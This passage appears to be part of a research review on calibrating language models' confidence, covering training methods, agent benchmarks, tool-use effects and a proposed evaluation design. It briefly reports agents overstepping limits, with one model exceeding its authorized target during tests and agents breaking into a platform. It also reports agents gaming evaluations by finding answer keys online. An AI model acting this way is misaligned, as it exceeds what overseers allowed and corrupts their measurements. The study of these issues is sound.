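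With code, the margin reward reduced the 3-billion-parameter model's ECE on MATH-500 mathematics problems from 0.151 to 0.057. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, ECE fell only from 0.692 to 0.573. If accuracy stayed near 18%, its level without the calibration reward, the model's mean confidence was still about 75%.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning ability limits its calibration on such problems. Weak reasoning does limit accuracy and may limit how well confidence ranks answers, but it doesn't make a high ECE inevitable. If the model had stated 18% confidence on every AIME problem, which is about its accuracy on them, its ECE would have been near zero. More likely, the model hadn't learned to lower its confidence enough on hard problems.

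### Separate estimates before and after reasoning

RLCR trains a model to state its confidence once, after its answer. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained models to state it twice, before reasoning and after answering. Before reasoning, the model can judge only how likely it is to solve the problem, but once it has answered, it can also judge that answer.

The estimates made before and after reasoning have separate targets. If a model solves a problem in six of ten attempts, the target before reasoning is 60% in all ten. The target after reasoning is 100% for the six correct answers and 0% for the four wrong ones. The reward adds 1 for a correct answer and a bonus for following the required format, and subtracts the squared error of each estimate.

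When a model estimates its confidence before reasoning, the choice of training target affects the noise in training more than it affects the best estimate. If six of ten attempts are correct, an estimate of 60% minimizes the squared error whether the model trains on the average success rate or on the ten individual outcomes. The choice matters more when the model states its confidence after answering, because a target of 60% for every attempt doesn't teach the model to lower its confidence when it detects a mistake.

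Finlay and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on about 30,000 mathematics problems. They first trained only the early estimate, because it otherwise collapsed to a few values. Attempts at the same problem shared one target and tended to get similar early estimates, so the part of the reward based on those estimates barely distinguished between attempts. The table shows the ECE of the estimate given after answering.

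| Question set | 7B, correct answers only | 7B, RLCR | 7B, CALIBER | 30B, correct answers only | 30B, RLCR | 30B, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (training task) | 0.211 | 0.092 | 0.028 | 0.162 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.317 | 0.161 | 0.082 | 0.418 | 0.144 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.789 | 0.546 | 0.296 | 0.942 | 0.437 | 0.399 |

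CALIBER's clearest advantage was on questions unlike those in training. On mathematics, the larger model did almost as well with RLCR as with CALIBER, and RLCR gave it a slightly higher AUROC (0.807 against 0.797). The researchers used the same mathematics questions to choose each model's best checkpoint and to report results, so the mathematics figures probably make every method look slightly better than it is.

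Models can remain overconfident after CALIBER training. The larger model answered only 5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and if nearly all of its calibration error was overconfidence, its stated confidence after training still averaged about 45%.

Training models to state their confidence only before reasoning worked poorly. On mathematics, the larger model had a low ECE of 0.023, but its AUROC was 0.508, which is close to chance. It had apparently learned its average success rate but little about which problems it would solve.

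Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets to test whether they mattered. With the swapped targets, both models had higher ECE on all three sets outside the training task, but the smaller model did slightly better on mathematics. The training schedules may explain part of the difference for the larger model, because its first stage lasted 100 steps with CALIBER but apparently 400 with swapped targets.

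Reasoning and answering usually changed the smaller model's stated confidence only a little. Outside mathematics, its confidence rose by an average of 5 points between the first and second estimate when its answer was right, and fell by an average of 4 points when it was wrong.

### Rewarding confidence during the chain

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, reward confidence at several points within a reasoning chain. They measure confidence with a probe, a small additional network that predicts the chance of a correct answer from the model's internal activity, rather than using the model's stated confidence.

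The method works in four steps:

1. It cuts a reasoning chain at several points and makes the model answer several times from each.
2. The share of correct answers at each point becomes the probe's training target.
3. Points with a share of at least 50% count as good, and the rest as bad.
4. The model earns its usual reward for a correct final answer, plus a bonus equal to the probe's average confidence at good points minus its average confidence at bad ones.

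The bonus is highest when the probe gives 100% at every good point, even one from which the model succeeds only 60% of the time, so the bonus by itself doesn't favor accurate probabilities. The probe's separate training keeps its predictions close to the observed shares. The bonus trains the main model, which may make good and bad points easier for the probe to tell apart.

Wang and colleagues started from a version of Qwen-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Across five mathematics sets, their method averaged 61.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.091, compared with 62.1% and 0.130 for a correctness-only reward. The starting model had an ECE of 0.101, so much of the benefit came from avoiding the way the correctness-only reward made calibration worse. RLCR had an ECE of 0.189, but its confidence was stated by the model while theirs came from a probe, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect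 of the reward from that of the probe.

A fairer comparison used the same probe throughout and changed only the reward. The table gives ECE on three sets of competition problems.

| Confidence reward | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error at the end | 0.200 | 0.224 | 0.317 |
| Squared error during the chain | 0.100 | 0.064 | 0.171 |
| Difference between good and bad points | 0.068 | 0.061 | 0.123 |

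Most of the improvement came from rewarding confidence during the reasoning chain instead of only at the end. Using the difference between good and bad points helped further, though hardly at all on AIME 2024.

The hard-easy effect remained. On MATH-500, where the model got 89% of the problems right, all its calibration error came from underconfidence. On AIME 2025, where it got 36% right, nearly all of it came from overconfidence.

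### What a trained model learns about itself

The models that Damani et al. and Finlay et al. trained for calibration were less well calibrated on questions unlike those in training. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer offer a possible explanation in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026). They trained ten open models to predict, before answering, how likely they were to get a multiple-choice question right. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the models answered without a reasoning chain. A probe supplied the trained confidence, as in the previous experiment.

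The researchers compared this confidence with two quantities. A model's accuracy on a question was the probability it gave to the correct option. Its consistency measured how strongly it favored any one option, right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − H / ln(M)

Here H is the entropy of the model's probabilities and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if the model always chooses the same one. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favored option is right, but its accuracy is 97% if that option is right and 1% if it is wrong.

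Before training, the models' stated confidence had an average correlation of only 0.04 with accuracy. After training, the probe's confidence had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on topics left out of training. Part of this gain may come from using a probe instead of stated confidence.

In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence tracked accuracy (correlation of 0.99) more closely than consistency (0.84). In medicine, where the test covered separate topics such as ophthalmology, it tracked consistency (0.94) more closely than accuracy (0.81). The confidence of models trained on arithmetic also tracked consistency more closely than accuracy on science and medicine tests. Across individual questions, confidence moved closer to consistency and further from accuracy as the questions became less similar to the training data.

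Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can learn from its results whether it is good or bad at a familiar kind of question. On an unfamiliar kind, it can rely only on how strongly it favors an answer. This is still useful because a competent model is usually right when it strongly favors an answer. That is why confidence on medical questions followed accuracy fairly well, though it followed consistency more closely.

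The method fails when a model consistently gives the same wrong answer. In the medical test, Qwen3.5-9B did this on many questions, and its confidence after training was often high on them. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its actual accuracy on many questions was close to zero.

Training a model to predict its own accuracy may therefore leave its most misleading errors in place, the ones it makes confidently and repeatedly. Checking whether repeated answers agree would not detect these errors either. Detecting them would require information from outside the model, such as graded answers to similar questions or a reliable source that contradicts the false belief. A reasoning chain might also expose some of them, but the experiment included neither reasoning nor tools.

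## What tests without tools measure and what they leave out

The training experiments mostly scored a model's confidence in single answers given without tools. Good calibration on such answers may not carry over to an agent, because an agent's confidence depends on more than its own knowledge. The table compares a typical test without tools to a typical end-to-end test, which scores the outcome of a whole agent run.

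| | Test without tools | End-to-end test |
|---|---|---|
| What the model predicts | Whether its answer is right | Whether the run will reach its goal |
| When it states confidence | Usually once, with the answer | Before, during or after the run |
| Who or what judges success | An answer key | An answer key, hidden software tests or the final state of a database |
| What affects the base rate | The model and the questions | Also the tools, time limits and retries |
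| Software around the model | A prompt and a grader | Also tools, memory and rules for stopping |
| Chance to ask, retry or recover | Only within the reasoning chain | Often |

### Predicting an answer and predicting an outcome

A model that states 80% confidence in the name of an enzyme is estimating the chance that it recalled the name correctly. An agent that repairs software must also account for tool failures and for hidden tests that check behavior the task description doesn't mention. It could be almost certain that its patch is correct and still be right to give the run only a 60% chance of passing.

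The base rate can vary widely even within one benchmark. In the pilot by Oh and colleagues, Kimi-K2.5 completed 44.7% of the customer-service tasks for a shop and 96.5% of those for a phone company. If it had stated 70% confidence on every task, it would have been about 25 points overconfident on the first set and about 26 points underconfident on the second.

Without tools, a model that has low confidence in its answer can only think longer, guess or abstain, whereas an agent can look something up or ask the user. If a customer's request fits two travel dates equally well, a booking agent that guesses has a 50% chance of picking the right one, but asking the customer could settle it. The agent's initial confidence estimate should therefore allow for what it expects to learn. This is hard to do well when the information comes from someone else. When Oh and colleagues used a second language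 model to play the customer, the agent model assigned markedly different probabilities to the customer's messages than the model that wrote them did.

Lin and colleagues argue that an estimate made during a run should help decide whether to step in, and they call the benefit of stepping in the intervention advantage. Suppose one run has a 20% chance of success whatever anyone does, while another has a 50% chance that would rise to 90% if a person answered a question. Someone with time to help only one should choose the second even though it has the higher confidence, so calibration alone isn't enough to decide which run to help.

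Most end-to-end tests can't show where an agent's confidence went wrong either. Oh and colleagues surveyed 44 agent benchmarks and found that only four evaluate every turn.

### Sources of error in end-to-end tests

A failing tool can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model states 80% confidence and would be right 80% of the time with a working search engine. If the engine silently fails on a random tenth of the questions and the model gets all of those wrong, its accuracy drops to 72% and it appears 8 points overconfident. As Lin and colleagues point out, a model can't estimate this kind of uncertainty by examining itself. It could, however, learn the engine's failure rate from past runs.

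Web pages add errors of their own, since a page may be out of date or contradict another. The answer key can also go out of date. If a company changes its chief executive after the key is written, an agent that correctly gives the new name will be marked wrong. Results from live search are also hard to repeat because the pages and their ranking change from week to week. A fixed collection of documents, as in BrowseComp-Plus, avoids this problem but doesn't test how an agent handles the open web.

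Early mistakes can spread with or without tools, but a model without tools can still revise all of its reasoning before it answers. An agent with tools may already have deleted a file or sent a message because of the mistake. Lin and colleagues consider early, confident and irreversible mistakes the main danger, because a check at the end can't undo them.

An agent with web access may also find the test's answers online. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web summary of results on the test of the same name, Anthropic blocked known sources that discuss the test when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.6 then reviewed the transcripts for answers that came from such sources, and Anthropic counted the confirmed cases as wrong.

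Counting answers copied from a leaked key as wrong is reasonable for an accuracy score, but it distorts calibration. Suppose an agent answers 100 questions and gets 65 right, five of them by finding the answer key. It states 99% confidence in those five. Marking them wrong lowers accuracy to 60% and adds 5 points to the signed gap, although the agent had good reason to be confident. Marking them correct would reward it for copying. For calibration, it is better to drop the five questions from both runs, with and without tools. Answers can also leak in tests without tools, since a model may have seen them in training, but no search record would reveal this.

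Agents can also succeed by going outside the task. OpenAI built a test of this after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for that model, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time when it ran without production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. Such a success is little evidence of whether the agent could have done the task as intended, so it is unclear how a calibration test should count it.

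### The cost of calling a tool

Giving a model tools changes its prompt and the way it must write, as well as the information it can get. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *Are Tools All We Need?* (This is not the team behind Holistic Trajectory Calibration.) They tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-mini on school arithmetic problems from GSM8K and factual questions from HotpotQA. Most of the problems and questions came with added text that was on topic but didn't help. The models had only a calculator for arithmetic, but for the factual questions they could also search and read sentences and compare values.

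Four of the conditions form a sequence, each adding one part of tool use:

1. The model reasons step by step without tools.
2. The prompt imposes the format of tool calls, but there are no tools.
3. The model can call a tool, but gets back a placeholder with no useful result.
4. The tool works normally.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The grading on HotpotQA was stricter for Qwen3-4B, so its HotpotQA figures aren't comparable with those of the other two models.

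| Condition | GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini | HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 85.4 | 91.4 | 90.7 | 74.8 | 84.2 | 87.1 |
| Format only | 84.8 | 78.6 | 86.8 | 70.9 | 84.0 | 85.7 |
| Placeholder results | 30.6 | 50.9 | 48.8 | 56.7 | 82.1 | 84.9 |
| Working tool | 52.1 | 75.8 | 76.6 | 72.3 | 83.0 | 86.4 |

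All three models did best without tools on both sets, though the differences on HotpotQA were small. On arithmetic, the format lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 12.8 points, the tool-calling procedure lowered it by another 27.6, and real tool results raised it by 24.8, for a net loss of 15.6. Between 70% and 79% of the arithmetic mistakes the models made with a working calculator were on problems they had solved without one.

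Zhang and colleagues call the loss a "tool-use tax", but the placeholder exaggerates how much of it comes from the calling procedure. A model that asks a calculator for a sum and gets nothing useful back has to cope with a broken tool, which is worse than just following a procedure. The placeholder also inflates the gain from real results, since much of that gain only undoes the damage. Comparing the second condition directly with the fourth avoids the placeholder. In that comparison, a working calculator lowers the score by 2.8 points for Qwen3-32B, 10.2 for GPT-4.1-mini and 32.8 for Qwen3-4B. On this reading, most of Qwen3-32B's loss comes from the format of the prompt.

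The added text doesn't explain the loss either, although the paper presents its finding as one about distracting text. On the original arithmetic problems, GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.2% without tools and 75.4% with the calculator, a gap of 17.8 points, compared with 14.1 points over all versions of the problems. The gap was also wider on the original problems for both Qwen models.

Even when the calculator returned the right final answer, GPT-4.1-mini got only 82.2% of the arithmetic problems right, fewer than it did without tools. The two Qwen models did slightly better with this calculator than without tools. Two small changes to the surrounding software, a trained check on whether the agent should stop and a prompt to reflect after each calculation, together raised Qwen3-4B's score from 50.6% to 74.9% on problems held out for testing.

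These models are small or older, and they could already do most of the arithmetic without tools. The tools also seem to have supplied no facts beyond the text the models had in every condition. The experiment therefore measures the drawbacks of tool use well but provides little evidence about its benefits on questions a model can't answer alone. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) describes a reasoning task in which two Qwen3 models relied on running code. When the researchers disabled code execution but kept the history of the run, the models chose the right next step at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance, and extra attempts didn't help.

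Zhang and colleagues didn't ask for confidence. But if Qwen3-4B had stated the same confidence with and without the calculator, its signed gap on arithmetic would have grown by 33 points, entirely because it solved fewer problems.

Commercial evaluations also change several things at once. With tools, Claude Mythos Preview could search the web, fetch pages, run code and work through up to 3 million tokens, with the software condensing its context every 50,000 tokens. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam was 64.7% with tools and 56.8% without, and the difference can't be credited to search alone.

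### Arguments for and against tests without tools

Critics say that tests without tools no longer reflect how people use models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compares such tests to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. He argues that intelligence belongs to a person or model together with their tools, and that human thought owes most of its distinctive power to inventions such as writing and mathematics. He expects benchmarks that exclude tools to lose their meaning as tools become standard.

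Krakauer's data don't test this claim. He analyzed the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks and found that one general factor explained less of the variation among models from mid-2024 than among those from the year before. He attributes part of this change to tools, but he did not compare the same model with and without them. His argument is also about intelligence, not calibration, and a test that measures a system's abilities poorly can still measure how well it judges its own answers.

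The critics' case is stronger for calibration in one respect, because a test without tools doesn't measure how often an agent's runs succeed when it states 80% confidence, which is what someone relying on the agent wants to know. Even estimates fitted to agent runs on one benchmark often failed on another, so there is little reason to expect confidence in unaided answers to transfer to agent runs.

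Defenders can reply that a test without tools is repeatable. Anyone with access to the same model can ask the same questions next year and get a comparable result, even if search engines have changed. The test also isolates how well a model's stated confidence matches the accuracy of its unaided answers. Teachers sometimes ban calculators for a similar reason, although they expect students to use them later.

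This self-knowledge helps an agent decide when to look something up. In Kale's experiment, models sometimes skipped a search they needed, and then always answered wrongly. A model can also overestimate its need for a tool. *To Call or Not to Call* found that GPT-5.5 rarely stated that it needed a calculator, yet sometimes used one after stating that it didn't. A test without tools can show whether a model recognizes what it doesn't know, but not whether it acts on that when tools are available.

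A calibration score measured without tools is a reasonable way to compare how well models judge what they know, but it is a poor guide to how much to trust a particular agent.

### What developers report

AI companies publish test results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran the same exam with and without tools, which is good practice. But accuracy alone doesn't show how tools affected calibration.

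The only subsection listed under hallucinations in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers conversations that users flagged. Calibration does not appear in any heading in the card's sections on safety, robustness, health, hallucinations, alignment and monitoring, though a calibration result could appear under another name. The card also lists a test with a broken search tool, under the heading of avoiding deceptive interactions with users. Such a test could easily include a request for the model's confidence, which should drop when the search fails.

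The calibration errors given earlier for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models on Humanity's Last Exam came from Scale AI, not from the developers. A developer that uses the exam's standard prompt already collects the stated confidences, so it could publish calibration with and without tools with almost no extra work.

Cards and leaderboards also need to identify the system tested. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic ran the model's agent safety tests without the additional safeguards it applies in production. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam. On some tests, Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and Fable 5 ranked at or near the top. It ranked significantly lower where testers counted refusals as failures. A refusal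 provides no stated confidence to score for calibration, and any confidence stated with a substitute answer is the other model's.

### A fair comparison

*PRIOR* (2026) is a good example of how to compare the same questions with and without tools, though it measures only accuracy. It tests models that can zoom into images and run code on 6,431 questions. For the condition without tools, it removes the tool descriptions from the prompt and keeps the questions, sampling settings and scoring the same. Each question counts in both conditions even if the model never used a tool, so the comparison isn't limited to questions where the model chose to use one.

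A calibration test could extend this design as follows:

1. With tools off, the model states its chance of being right before it starts, and again with its answer.
2. In a fresh conversation with tools on, it learns which tools it will have and gives the same two estimates.
3. Both conditions use the same token limit, grader and rule for replies with no confidence.
4. A third condition uses the format of tool calls without any tools, to measure the effect of the prompt.
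5. For each condition and each estimate, the researchers report accuracy, signed gap, Brier score and AUROC.

The third condition has a precedent in *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026), a study of agents that work with images. The study also sorts questions by whether the model was right only with tools, only without them, in both cases or in neither. Many answers that a tool seemed to contribute to were ones the model could already give without it.

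Suppose a model answers 100 questions twice, once with tools and once without. It gets 50 right both times, 20 only with tools, 5 only without them, and 25 wrong both times. Without tools, it states 80% confidence in 50 answers, of which 35 are right, and 60% in the other 50, of which 20 are right. With tools, it states 95% confidence in 80 answers, of which 60 are right, and 70% in the other 20, of which 10 are right.

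| Measure | Tools off | Tools on |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 55 | 70 |
| Mean confidence (%) | 70 | 90 |
| Signed gap (points) | +15 | +20 |
| Brier score | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| AUROC | 0.65 | 0.60 |

With tools on, the model became more overconfident and worse at ranking its answers, even though its Brier score improved slightly. The score improved because accuracy moved further from 50%, which lowered the base-rate term from 0.248 to 0.210. If the model had stated its average accuracy for every answer, its Brier score would have been better in both conditions, by 0.002 with tools off and by 0.030 with them on.

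Confidence estimates that the model gives before starting a question help explain a change like this. If the model states 65% beforehand with tools off and 88% with tools on, most of the rise comes from having search available. If it states about 65% beforehand in both conditions and reaches 90% only after searching, the search results or the act of searching raised its confidence. Asking for an early estimate might also change how the model works, so researchers should check by running some questions without one.

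Using more questions also makes the estimates more precise. In the example, accuracy rose by 15 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 9 points. With 1,000 questions and the same pattern of results, the margin would be about 3 points. The margins for the signed gap and AUROC should come from resampling questions, keeping each question's results from all conditions together.

Some tasks can't be done without tools, such as booking a flight or repairing a large repository the model has never seen. For these, researchers can vary the quality of a tool instead of removing it, as in the tests with BrowseComp-Plus, and check whether the agent's confidence changes as much as its success rate.
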